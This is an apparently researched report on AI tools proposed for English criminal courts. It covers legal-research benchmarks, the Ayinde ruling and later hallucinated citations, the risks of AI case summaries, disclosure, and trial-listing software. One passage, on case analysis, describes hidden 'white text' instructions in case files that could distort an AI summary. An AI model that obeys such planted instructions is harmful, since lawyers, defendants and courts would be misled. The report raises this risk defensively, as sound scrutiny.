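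*VLAIR*, published by the benchmarking company Vals AI in October 2025, found that AI did better at legal research than lawyers working without it. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law. Three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them, as did lawyers from an American firm, who could use any research resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 per cent and presentation for 10 per cent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools, at about 80 per cent, but its sources were weaker. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, mainly those that needed context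 and judgement.

The result looks worse for lawyers than it is. Vals AI acknowledged that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lost them marks for completeness. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders in legal research did not take part. Vendors were also free to withdraw before publication. The study also tested AI against lawyers, while the ministry proposes that lawyers use it.

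Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* covers stronger models, comparing 27 on American law. Claude Opus 5 leads with 55 per cent on a strict measure of accuracy, taking about 31 minutes and costing $6.76 per task. Claude Fable 5 scored 50 per cent in 22 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 per cent in 77 minutes. A language model marked the answers. Scores are much higher on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a set of legal reasoning tasks. In October, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all stood at about 88 per cent, answering in around ten seconds. Reasoning about a legal text seems to be much easier for these models than finding the right texts and building a complete answer from them.

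A developer starting work on the Crown Court assistants in late 2026 could use better models than most of these studies did. Das and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, and Liu and colleagues up to GPT-5.1, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6. The top models on the *Legal Research Bench* also have successors now. However, none of these tests used English law, so an assistant for the Crown Court would need its own tests.

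Most of the evidence on time saved comes from related legal tasks in which people did not have to find the law themselves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In another, with 206 law students, software that highlighted the important passages in a legal complaint cut the time taken by 30 per cent, while AI summaries alone saved no time. The paper also reports its own randomised trial, in which an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt-collection cases.

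### The Ayinde judgment

The main English authority on false citations is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave judgment on 6 June 2025 in two cases that other judges had referred to them over concerns about the lawyers' conduct.

In the first, a man was suing Haringey council for failing to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the statute says it "may".

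The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked about them. The barrister drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had hired her sent it. An earlier judge ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

She denied using AI, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp and Johnson thought that either she had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, and that both would be contempt of court. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were open questions about her supervision, but warned that their leniency was "not a precedent". They referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

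The second case was an £89.4 million claim by a businessman, Hamad Al-Haroun, against Qatar National Bank. His side's documents contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. Al-Haroun did the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was being asked to rely on it. The court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, which ruled out contempt, but it referred him and his firm to their regulator.

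The judges said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. Their examples were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, because guidance alone had not worked.

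A court can publicly criticise the lawyer, make a costs order, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator. The judges said that criticism alone would rarely be enough. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, but it requires proof that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. In the worst cases the court can involve the police, because deliberately misleading a court can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

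The judges also doubted that telling an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure helps much. Demir's results support them, since the models often chose a wrong ruling even when "none of these" was an option. Later evidence weakens the judges' remark that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". A month after they wrote it, a paid version of ChatGPT outscored the lawyers in the Vals AI study, although its accuracy score of 80 per cent means a lawyer would still have a lot to check.

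### False citations since Ayinde

The fireworks appeal is the most relevant later example for criminal courts, because the CPS was responsible for the false citations. A CPS lawyer cited the two non-existent cases in a document dated 3 June 2025, three days before the Ayinde judgment. A barrister working for the CPS repeated them in a second document on 12 June, six days after the judgment. A judge then gave permission for the appeal without anyone noticing that the cases did not exist.

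Nobody challenged the citations for eight months. Then the barrister raised the problem with the CPS, and the woman's lawyers did the same shortly afterwards. By then the prosecution had filed a new written argument that left out the false cases without explanation. The High Court heard the appeal a week later.

The CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI, but blamed the reviewing lawyer's failure to check them. Managers checked 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found no similar problems. The CPS had also wrongly said that its barrister missed the error, and sent a correction on 9 June 2026, the day Lammy announced the AI legal assistants. The judge accepted the CPS's apology. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* noted no sign that the judge had applied the Ayinde guidance on whether to take further action. It also quoted Matthew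 Lee, a barrister who tracks such cases, as saying that later readers may assume someone has already checked a citation that has appeared more than once.

Other errors have been subtler. According to Doughty Street Chambers, one party at the UK Intellectual Property Office cited only real cases but included three fake quotations from them.

In *Cork v Smith*, an insolvency case, a junior solicitor at the large firm Pinsent Masons used AI for research and received false text presented as one of the Insolvency Rules. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026), courts almost always decide that kind of application on paper, but the judge ordered a hearing because the firm's letters contained misleading statements.

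In an asylum case, a judge found that a barrister had relied on fictitious cases and then tried to hide his use of AI (Legal Cheek, *Judge finds barrister relied on ‘entirely fictitious’ AI-generated cases*). Courts have been more lenient with people who have no lawyer. The Court of Appeal accepted that a mother who represented herself in a family case had not meant to mislead anyone (Law Society of Ireland, *London court absolves mother after AI use*, 2025).

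Lee first counted at least 31 reports of false AI material in UK cases, and later counted 47 suspected or confirmed cases in *Introducing the AI Deepfake Database, 47 UK Hallucination Cases*. A worldwide tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. These counts probably understate errors of this kind, because someone has to read the case to find them, whereas anyone can discover that a case does not exist. The counts also cannot be used to work out an error rate, since nobody knows how many documents lawyers have prepared with AI and checked properly.

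### How much time is left after checking

In an invented example, a barrister needs 60 minutes to research a point of law by hand. With an AI assistant, the search takes 10 minutes and checking the answer takes 30. The barrister saves 20 minutes, or a third of the time, although a supplier could truthfully advertise that the search took 83 per cent less time.

That assumes the answer is usable once checked. If one answer in five is so flawed that the barrister has to start again by hand, the average time is 10 + 30 + (0.2 × 60) = 52 minutes, and the saving falls to 8 minutes. If one in three is that flawed, the assistant saves no time.

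| How the barrister works | Average minutes | Minutes saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| By hand | 60 | 0 |
| AI, checked, every answer usable | 40 | 20 |
| AI, checked, one answer in five redone by hand | 52 | 8 |
| AI, unchecked | 10 | 50 |

Skipping the check saves another 30 minutes when the answer is sound. But if one unchecked answer in ten puts a serious error before the court, and each error takes up more than five hours of people's time in total, more time is lost than saved. The CPS's two false citations very probably took up more than that, given the searches by the other side's lawyers, the letters to the court and the review of 78 cases. Much of this time is lost by people who never used the tool, so a lawyer in a hurry may still save time by not checking. A mistake about the law in a criminal case can also affect whether someone goes to prison, which can't be measured in minutes.

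The example understates the value of AI in one respect, because it assumes that research by hand is free of errors. The lawyers in the Vals AI study scored only 69 per cent. A barrister who would otherwise have missed an important case might gain more from a second search by AI than from the minutes saved.

The example also suggests that better design would help most by shortening the check. Cutting it from 30 minutes to 15, perhaps with links to the exact paragraph and a warning when a later court has overruled a case, would save more time than cutting the search from 10 minutes to one.

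## How an AI assistant analyses case papers

Besides legal research, the Ministry of Justice promised help with "case analysis", which it did not define. In a criminal case, this could mean summarising witness statements, building a chronology, finding contradictions, matching the evidence to what the prosecution has to prove, or listing what is missing. A lawyer can check a point of law in a public database, but has to read the witness statement itself to check a summary of it.

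Finding a contradiction is harder than summarising one statement, because the software has to compare documents that may be hundreds of pages apart. Listing what is missing is also harder, because it requires some knowledge of what a complete file would contain. For example, if a witness mentions a security camera above the door and the file has no footage, a good assistant would point that out.

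If a man is charged with wounding with intent after a stabbing outside a pub, the prosecution must prove that he wounded the victim, acted unlawfully (so not in self-defence) and intended really serious harm. An assistant could put the surgeon's report under the first point, the accounts of who struck first under the second and any threatening messages under the third. If it found no evidence of that intent, his barrister would have a reason to press for a less serious charge.

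### The papers and the systems that hold them

A Crown Court file typically contains witness statements, records of police interviews, downloads from phones, and reports from doctors and forensic scientists. The prosecution sends the first details of its case to the court through the Common Platform, HMCTS's online system for criminal cases. Crown Court lawyers have usually read the evidence in a separate Digital Case System. The police are due to move to a new Digital Case File, which will replace some of their standard forms, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (July 2026), the government's response to two reviews of how prosecutors share material with the defence.

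An assistant would need a secure connection to these systems. Otherwise lawyers would have to copy files into it by hand, and it could work from an old version of the case.

### From scanned pages to a chronology

The software first turns scanned pages into text. Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing* reports that HMCTS handles over eight million paper forms a year, and that the Ministry of Justice has piloted machine reading of them and called it faster and more accurate. Forms are fairly easy to read because the boxes are always in the same place. A police officer's handwritten notes are harder. If the software misreads a digit, 10.50 pm can become 10.30 pm, and every later step then repeats the error.

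Next, the software splits the file into pieces. The newest language models accept hundreds of pages at once, but a phone download can be far longer. The software can split the file by document, which keeps each statement whole, or by length, which is simpler but can separate an answer from its question.

The model then extracts facts from each piece. A useful record of a fact includes the event, the time, who reported it, how sure they were and the page number. The software works out which records refer to the same event or person, and combines all the records into a chronology or a summary. Finally, a person checks the result against the papers.

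In the pub case, three records might help to show when the defendant left. (The details are invented.)

| Source | Page | Time | What it contains |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Barmaid's statement | 14 | 11.10 pm | She saw the defendant leave "as I was locking up" |
| Taxi driver's statement | 31 | 10.50 pm | He picked up a man in a grey jacket "about ten to eleven, maybe a bit before" |
| Emergency call log | 52 | 11.02 pm | First call reporting the stabbing |

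If the taxi driver is right and his passenger was the defendant, the defendant had probably left before the stabbing, but if the barmaid is right, he was still there. A language model could easily write, "The defendant left the pub by taxi at around 11 pm, at about the time of the stabbing." That sentence omits the conflict between the witnesses, and with it a possible alibi, even though 11 pm is within ten minutes of both their times. It also states as fact that the passenger was the defendant, which the driver never said.

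A better summary is clumsier: "Time of leaving disputed: 11.10 pm (barmaid, p. 14) or about 10.50 pm (taxi driver, p. 31, passenger not identified). First emergency call 11.02 pm (p. 52)." A defence lawyer who read that would ask for the taxi firm's booking records. Developers can make such summaries more likely by having the software compare the extracted records before it writes prose, and by instructing it never to merge two different times.

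### How a summary misleads

Any summary leaves out most of the file, so leaving out a detail is a fault only if the detail matters. Whether it matters often depends on the defence. For example, whether the victim was left-handed may seem irrelevant until the defendant says he was fending off a blow from the left. An assistant that summarises the file before the defence has set out its case has to predict which details will matter.

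Wrong attribution is a particular risk with police interviews, because officers put allegations to the suspect. If an officer says "You had the knife, didn't you?" and the suspect replies "No comment", a summary may record as fact that the suspect had the knife. Similarly, if a witness repeats what a friend told her, the summary may present it as something she saw.

Leaving out uncertainty is a greater problem when summarising expert reports. A forensic scientist may write that DNA findings give "moderate support" to the view that the defendant handled the knife. A summary that says "DNA links the defendant to the knife" makes a much stronger claim, and a jury would hear the difference as soon as the scientist gave evidence.

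Long files make all of this worse. Suppose a witness explains on page 3 that "Daz" is the defendant's nickname, and the name next appears in a message on page 900. If the software processes the two pages separately, it may not connect the message to him. Summarising in stages also loses detail each time. If the software summarises each document, then each group of documents, then the whole case, and keeps 95 per cent of the important details at each stage (an invented rate), it ends up with:

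0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86 per cent

About one important detail in seven has then disappeared, even though each stage looked accurate.

Page references help a checker find false statements in a summary, but finding omissions requires reading pages that the summary does not cite. The checker may also be affected by anchoring, where an early impression sways later judgement. A barrister who has already read in the summary that the defendant left at around 11 pm may accept the taxi driver's "about ten to eleven" as near enough.

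Documents can also contain text that a computer can read but a person cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. The judiciary's October 2025 guidance warned judges about this "white text", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025). Instructions hidden this way could distort a summary without leaving a visible trace. Criminal files are vulnerable because much of their material comes from people with an interest in the result.

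In the same guidance, the judiciary accepted AI for summarising text if the judge checks the result, but did not recommend it for analysis because its reasoning is often unconvincing. Judges must still read the evidence themselves. The guidance does not rule out an assistant for barristers, because it was written for judges and mainly concerns public chatbots, many of them now outdated. But the ministry wants to build lawyers a tool for analysis, which judges have been advised not to use AI for.

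### A measured trial, on asylum interviews

The most useful British figures come from asylum casework rather than the courts. Between May and October 2024, asylum decision-makers tried a language model that summarised interview transcripts, some 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

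Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. But technical specialists had checked every summary before the officials saw it, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time, so if a check took longer than that, the trial used more working time than it saved.

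The officials also worked only with summaries that had passed the checks. A barrister using an unchecked tool with the same error rate would receive a faulty summary in about one case in eleven. A model from late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes than one from 2024. But an asylum interview is a single document about one person's account, and the trial did not test whether the software could spot a conflict between two witnesses.

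Only 26 officials answered the survey after the first phase. Twenty said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information, and six were not fully confident in it. The developers had left out page references to keep the tool simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. This fits the earlier experiment in which law students saved time with highlighted passages but not with AI summaries alone, and suggests that showing readers where to look may help them more than giving them a shorter text.

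The Home Office found similar decision quality with and without the tool in the sample it reviewed. None of the 11 officials interviewed after the second phase felt the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence against anchoring, because people often do not notice it in themselves. A stronger test would be to plant an error in some summaries and count how many readers repeated it.

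The Home Office recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout. Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* reported that the rollout was due in April 2026. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for border security and asylum and now Justice Secretary, defended the tool and stressed that a person, not the tool, would always decide a claim.

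### Summaries in courts and tribunals

Courts in England and Wales are testing similar tools, but much less detail has been published. In February 2026, Lammy promised to pilot AI for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts, Computer Weekly reported. In April, HMCTS (2026) listed case summarisation among the uses it was exploring. By July, a tool for case summaries and "early case triage" was being piloted, according to the Home Office. Leveson had recommended summaries, built around a standard set of questions, to help court staff review the prosecution's initial papers. The pilot's stated purpose, to explore how AI can support judicial decision-making, is broader.

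Sackman went further in September, saying that the ministry was adopting "case summarisation tools for our judges", according to Rose (2026) in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*. None of these announcements included figures on accuracy or time. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress report with figures up to September 2026, has no case study of a tool that summarises court cases. It lists Copilot Chat, a general assistant that all ministry staff can use for tasks such as summarising.

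Immigration tribunal judges have had training on a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to use it when they prepare hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The experts it quoted considered current models unreliable and wanted close monitoring for errors before wide use. The tribunals had 104,400 asylum appeals waiting, nearly double the number a year earlier, which makes it tempting to rely on a quick summary.

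Supporters expect AI to catch things that tired readers miss. According to Legal Futures' *Introducing AI “should be next phase of tribunal reform”*, the Administrative Justice Council, which advises on tribunals, said AI could highlight key issues and inconsistencies in long bundles and witness statements. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) says AI could free scarce professional time, provided it supports professional judgement instead of displacing it. Both benefits are plausible, but neither the council's suggestion nor the asylum trial shows how often software finds real inconsistencies in a criminal file or raises false ones.

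### The court-staff tool that was said to work

According to Furnival Chambers, an evaluation found that the "knowledge retrieval assistant" piloted by HMCTS helped court staff find and digest information faster, and so sped up case management. Furnival Chambers gave no numbers and did not name the evaluation.

Furnival's claim probably originated with PA Consulting, the company that built the tool. In *Unlocking public sector productivity with AI innovation*, one of the firm's engineers says in very similar words that its work with court staff showed that they could "digest key information more quickly", which would increase the pace of case administration. PA Consulting gives no number of users, no comparison group and no measured saving. Its only figure for time is that staff could previously take "tens of minutes" to find the right guidance.

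The tool searches more than 300 documents of staff procedures and guidance, then writes a short answer with a citation. This may well help a clerk who needs to know how to process an unusual application. But the tool does not analyse case papers, so it provides no evidence about whether software can notice when two witnesses disagree.

### AI in disclosure

Analysing case papers differs from disclosure because the lawyers already have the papers. In disclosure, police and prosecutors go through everything the investigation gathered, including material they will not use at trial, and decide what to give the defence. The Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, led by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC, sets out the legal test in *Disclosure in the Digital Age*. The prosecutor must hand over anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or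 helping the defence.

A disclosure officer, usually from the police, examines the unused material, lists it on schedules and flags items that may meet the test for disclosure. The prosecutor then decides what to disclose. The defence normally receives the main schedule, and the prosecution keeps a separate schedule of sensitive items.

In the pub case, the unused material might include a message in which the victim threatened the defendant an hour before the stabbing, which would support a claim of self-defence. If a defence lawyer's AI assistant overlooked the message in the case papers, the lawyer could still find it, but if police software overlooked it during disclosure, the defence might never learn that it existed.

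The main argument for using AI is the volume of material. The Home Office says about 20,000 devices may be waiting for police analysis at any time. Reading 50,000 messages at five seconds each would take one officer 69 hours, and the officer would not stay attentive throughout. In its July 2026 response, the government accepted most of Fisher's and Leveson's proposals on technology, though often only in principle or as a pilot.

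| Subject | Government's position in July 2026 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the material | Change the official code so that nobody has to review every item by hand | How agencies will check the items that software sets aside |
| Schedules | Develop technology to help write them, in phased pilots | Which tools, and how accurate they must be |
| Rules for AI | Write a protocol covering testing, records, bias and human oversight | The contents |
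| Telling the defence which tools the prosecution used | Agreed in principle, with assurance for whole organisations instead of certificates from individual officers | How much detail the defence will get |
| Search terms proposed by the defence | Agreed in principle | How this would work with AI tools |
| Defence access to the prosecution's tools | Explore a pilot in which judges could settle the question in the most complex cases | Whether the pilot goes ahead |

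The government described the technology as an aid to professional judgement. It also said most police forces already have AI tools for removing personal details from text, a less risky use because a mistake is usually visible on the page.

In *Modernising disclosure in criminal cases* (2026), the law firm Stone King questioned whether AI would save time if people still had to review everything it produced. The objection is strong for schedules, where someone has to compare each AI-written description with the document. It is weaker for the first sift, because the government plans to let officers leave some items unread. Most of the time savings would come from this sift, where errors are also hardest to find.

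Imagine that 40 of the 50,000 messages meet the legal test. The software flags 1,000 messages, including 38 of the 40, and leaves two among the other 49,000. An officer then reads a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages as a check. The chance of finding at least one of the missing two is:

1 − (48,000 ÷ 49,000)² ≈ 4 per cent

Random checks can show that a tool is missing a lot, but they are unlikely to find the one message that matters in a particular case. Search terms from the defence could work better, since the defendant may remember the threat and roughly when it arrived. A human reader would miss some messages too, so a fair test would compare the tool with a tired officer. The government wants to test schedule-writing tools in working conditions before wider use, but has not published an error rate for the tools or for officers.

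### Whether the defence would have an equal tool

The ministry's phrase "legal professionals" could include defence lawyers, but the ministry has not promised to give them AI assistants or said who would pay. The Home Office cites £115 million over three years for AI and automation in policing, but the July response contains no equivalent fund for the defence.

Some defence lawyers already have good software. In an Old Bailey trial that the ministry has cited, the defence used a product from the British company Luminance to analyse 10,000 documents, which Legal Cheek reported saved £50,000 and four weeks. A small legal aid firm may not be able to buy the same help. Furnival Chambers gave all 92 of its barristers an AI research service in July 2025, and its author knew of no other criminal chambers with the same one. Sackman has warned of a "two-tier system" in which big City law firms race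 ahead of the courts. The same could happen between the prosecution and the defence, or between rich and poor defendants.

If only the prosecution had the tool, it could prepare and serve evidence faster, but the defence would still read it at the old pace. Defence lawyers might then ask for more time, and the trial would start no sooner. Defence lawyers would also be less able to catch mistakes in the prosecution's account of the evidence. Giving the tool only to the defence would be less unfair, because the prosecution has to prove its case, but late and unexpected points from the defence could still delay a trial.

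PROBabLE Futures, an academic project on AI in criminal justice, suggested in its *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) that summarising tools could help both sides and reduce delays, but it raised concerns about the skills and resources needed to check the output. Giving a defence solicitor a licence for such a tool without paying for the hours of checking would therefore leave much of the inequality between prosecution and defence in place.

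If both sides use the same system and it overlooks the taxi driver, both sides may miss him. A defence lawyer's questions to the system would also reveal a good deal about the defence, so neither the prosecution nor the ministry should be able to see them. Separate tools might catch more errors, but at a higher price.

A judge's use of a summary creates a further imbalance. Leveson's recommendation concerned the initial details of the prosecution case, which give the prosecution's account before the defence has answered. Even an accurate summary of them would be one-sided, and a judge who read it first might give it too much weight. HMCTS has a principle that people should be able to contest the output of an AI system (O'Reilly, 2026, *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*). To contest a summary, the defence would have to see it. The government's three-sentence description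 of its summarising pilot does not mention the defence.

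## How AI could help decide which trials are heard when

The listing tool would help courts with dates, courtrooms and judges, not with law or evidence.

### How a listing officer fills the diary

Each Crown Court centre has a Resident Judge, who is responsible for its listing. Listing officers manage the diary day to day under the judge's direction, and the Ministry of Justice implied in February that they still do much of this work with pen and paper.

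To schedule a trial, the officer needs to know roughly how many days it will take, and then find a courtroom, a judge, and dates that suit the witnesses and advocates. Some of the limits are strict. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026) allows only a High Court judge or a specially authorised circuit judge to try a murder, and requires judges below the High Court to have authorisation and training to try sexual offences. If the defendant is in custody, the court must try to start the trial within his custody time limit, which restricts how long he can be held beforehand. Ordinary software can check rules like these, because each has a yes-or-no answer.

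It is harder to know whether a trial will go ahead. Only about half of the trials listed between April and June 2026 could have started on their date, even counting those that were ready but lost their place to another trial. If each trial had its own courtroom, roughly half of the courtrooms would have no trial to start on the first morning. Listing officers therefore overlist, using their experience to guess which trials won't go ahead.

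When courts misjudge when a trial can be heard, witnesses and lawyers suffer. Some courts used a "warned list", under which a trial could be called on at any time within a fortnight. In *R v PBN*, the Court of Appeal dealt with a case whose first real trial date came in August 2025, almost six years after the incident. According to CaseMine's commentary on the judgment, *R v PBN & Ors*, the court considered two-week warned lists often unrealistic, because criminal advocates are scarce and witnesses have to stay on call with no guarantee of a hearing.

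### What the National Listing Framework changed

Under the framework, judges should prioritise cases by the "human impact of delay", meaning the effect of waiting on the people involved and on the fairness of the trial. The judge puts each case in one of seven tiers at the plea and trial preparation hearing. Most cases should fall into the first four.

| Tier | Typical cases | Usual listing |
|---|---|---|
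| 1 | Someone died, or a victim, witness or defendant is highly vulnerable | Fixed Date |
| 2 | Delay would do material harm, as in most sexual offence cases, or the trial will last more than five days | Fixed Date |
| 3 | Other cases that need evidence from ordinary witnesses | Flexible Date |
| 4 | Mostly police or documentary evidence, or suitable for a short trial | Flexible Date |

The remaining tiers cover cases for High Court judges, terrorism and economic crime. The earlier pub stabbing would probably be in Tier 2, because the case depends heavily on whether a barmaid and a taxi driver remember the time correctly. Whether the defendant is in custody affects the tier but does not decide it. Offence type and seriousness do not decide it either, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance Note No. 5 Guidance for Practitioners* (2026).

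A Fixed Date requires a high level of confidence that a judge and courtroom will be free that day. A Flexible Date requires only a reasonable expectation that the court can fit the trial into a period of no more than a week, half the old on-call period of a fortnight. The framework also bans the words "floater" and "backer", which were used for trials without a firm slot. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026) explains that these words had come to mean different things in different courts.

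Courts may still list more trials than they can hear, but they must first consider how likely the cases are to collapse and what happens to the people in a case that the court doesn't reach. They must also tell the parties what kind of listing their case has. If there isn't enough court time for a trial, the case must go back before a judge, and staff can't give it a new date themselves. A Flexible Date trial that misses its period should get a Fixed Date next time, as far as practicable.

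The timetable before a trial limits when a prediction is useful. The advance list comes out four weeks before the trial week, the case progression meeting follows at three weeks, and the firm list comes out at two, by which time a Flexible Date trial should normally have a specific day. The draft daily list appears by noon on the day before the hearing, and the final version by 3.30 pm. A warning that afternoon that a trial is in trouble can do little more than save someone a journey. A warning is most useful before the case progression meeting, when there is still time to fix the problem or bring another trial forward.

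Leveson's recommendation 92, which the Judiciary of England and Wales reproduced in its July response, called for a definitive list of factors, each with "an objective weighting", in a form that could readily become a digital tool. The judges supplied the list and marked some factors as primary and others as secondary, but they gave no numerical weights. Software can therefore read the tier a judge has chosen, but it can't calculate the tier by adding up a score.

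### What is known about J-AI

According to New Law Journal's *Fast lanes, J-AI & strategic listing to speed up justice* (2026), the J-AI listing assistant that Lammy announced in February is based on technology that the NHS uses to speed up its processes and cut waiting times. He wanted a national rollout "as soon as possible" if a pilot succeeded. In a written statement to UK Parliament the same month, ministers said they wanted the tool, which was being piloted at Preston and Isleworth, to give listing officers better information about how long cases would take.

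The ministry has still not publicly confirmed that J-AI is the listing tool it described in June, though ministers have named no other. The judiciary wrote in July that HMCTS was developing "listing tools", so there may be more than one. Dunton (2026) reported in *Lammy* that the June plans also included "streamlined case management processes", which could be J-AI, part of it or something else.

Neither HMCTS nor the judiciary appears to have published any results from Preston or Isleworth. Without those results, nobody outside the pilots can tell whether the tool predicts trial length better than a listing officer does.

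The government's full response to Leveson, published on 12 October, does not seem to have changed the plan. Recommendation 92 was already in force as the framework, and in February ministers had answered recommendations 94 and 95, on technology and particularly AI in scheduling, by pointing to the pilots. The Ministry of Justice said in October that it accepted the "overwhelming majority" of the 180 recommendations, at least in principle, but its press release did not mention the listing tool. Hilborne (2026), in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market*, names several AI recommendations that the government accepted, on police evidence, prosecutors' decisions, translation and transcription, but none on listing.

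### Predicting how long a trial will take

The ministry has not published J-AI's inputs. A tool of this kind would normally learn from finished trials, comparing how many days each took with the charge, the number of defendants and witnesses, the need for an interpreter and the lawyers' estimate. It would then look for similar features in a new case.

A range is more useful than a single number. Suppose that, of past trials like this one, half took four days, three in ten took five and one in five took seven. (The numbers are invented.) The average is:

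(0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 7) = 4.9 days

If the court allows five days, one trial in five will over-run by two days and delay the next trial. A seven-day slot would prevent over-runs but leave the courtroom unused for about two days on average. A listing officer who can see the whole range of likely lengths might choose five days and follow the trial with one that can wait until Wednesday. An officer who saw only the average would not know to plan for an over-run.

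The past records may not all use the same definition of trial length. In a protocol for local lawyers, the Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026) define a trial estimate as the time from swearing in the jury to the moment it retires to consider its verdict, while the national framework also includes the jury's deliberation. A trial with four days of evidence and speeches and one day of deliberation is therefore a four-day trial under the first definition and a five-day trial under the second. Software trained on a mixture of the two would be wrong by a day in some courts, and nobody could tell why from the prediction alone.

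Cracked trials cause a different problem, because they have no length to train a model on. The model has to be trained on cases that both sides fought to the end, and these may well be longer than the cracked trials would have been. Its predictions also apply only if the trial goes ahead.

Once courts use the predictions, their accuracy becomes harder to measure. Under the framework, lawyers are supposed to manage a trial so that it finishes within its estimate. If the software predicts four days and the judge adopts that figure, the barristers may drop a witness or shorten their questions to fit. The prediction will then appear correct even if the trial needed a fifth day.

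Hospitals face a similar problem when they plan operations, since a long one delays the next patient and a cancelled one leaves the theatre empty. But a hospital may have done thousands of hip replacements, while two trials for wounding can have little in common beyond the charge. A court also relies on barristers it doesn't employ and prison vans it doesn't run, whereas a hospital employs its surgeons and nurses. Most patients want their operation, but some defendants would rather wait, and a defendant can plead guilty on the morning of the trial, which makes the trial unnecessary.

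Evidence from the NHS would therefore be most relevant to predicting how long trials will last, which ministers described in February as J-AI's purpose, and much less relevant to predicting which trials will go ahead. Neither the written statement nor New Law Journal's article names the NHS system or reports how much it improved scheduling, so the comparison explains where the idea came from but doesn't show that it works.

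### Judging whether a case is ready

The framework forbids a court from listing a trial unless the case is ready or should be ready by the date. To check this, software could look for certificates of trial readiness, missed deadlines, unserved prosecution evidence, and witnesses who have not confirmed that they can attend. The framework also allows the Senior Presiding Judge, who oversees listing nationally, to require lawyers to supply such information in a standard form and keep it up to date, which may improve the software as much as better AI would.

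The most useful output would be a short list of doubtful cases for the case progression meeting. If a court has 30 trials coming up and the software finds a problem in six, staff can spend the meeting on those. The list would be much less helpful if it gave only a score such as "62 per cent ready", because a case co-ordinator needs a reason, such as "Expert report due 3 March, not received", to know whom to ring.

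The court may lose a day if the tool wrongly passes a case as ready, and a trial may lose a date it could have kept if the tool wrongly marks it as unready. The second error is harder to discover because nobody finds out whether the trial could have gone ahead. The reliability of certificates also depends on the lawyers who sign them, and even a certificate that a solicitor signs in good faith can turn out to be wrong if a witness later goes abroad.

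The software is likely to have less information from the defence than from the prosecution. Prosecutors always take part in the case progression meeting, but defence lawyers attend only if the court arranges it, and otherwise have to send in comments. If the software draws mainly on prosecution records, it could show a case as ready when the defence is still waiting for its own psychiatrist. A defence firm that reports its problems might also look less prepared than one that reports nothing.

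Courts have tried to solve this problem without AI. Liverpool Crown Court piloted "final review hearings" before trial, and Leveson recommended them for the whole country, subject to a proper evaluation. The judges pointed instead to the framework's case progression meeting, which staff run. A fair test of the software would compare it with a well-run meeting, since a few phone calls to solicitors might uncover most of the same problems.

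### Predicting which trials will crack

A case can be ready for trial and still crack. According to the Law Gazette, the Lady Chief Justice suggested that AI might one day predict which cases will crack, and added that good listing officers already make this judgement when they draw up their lists.

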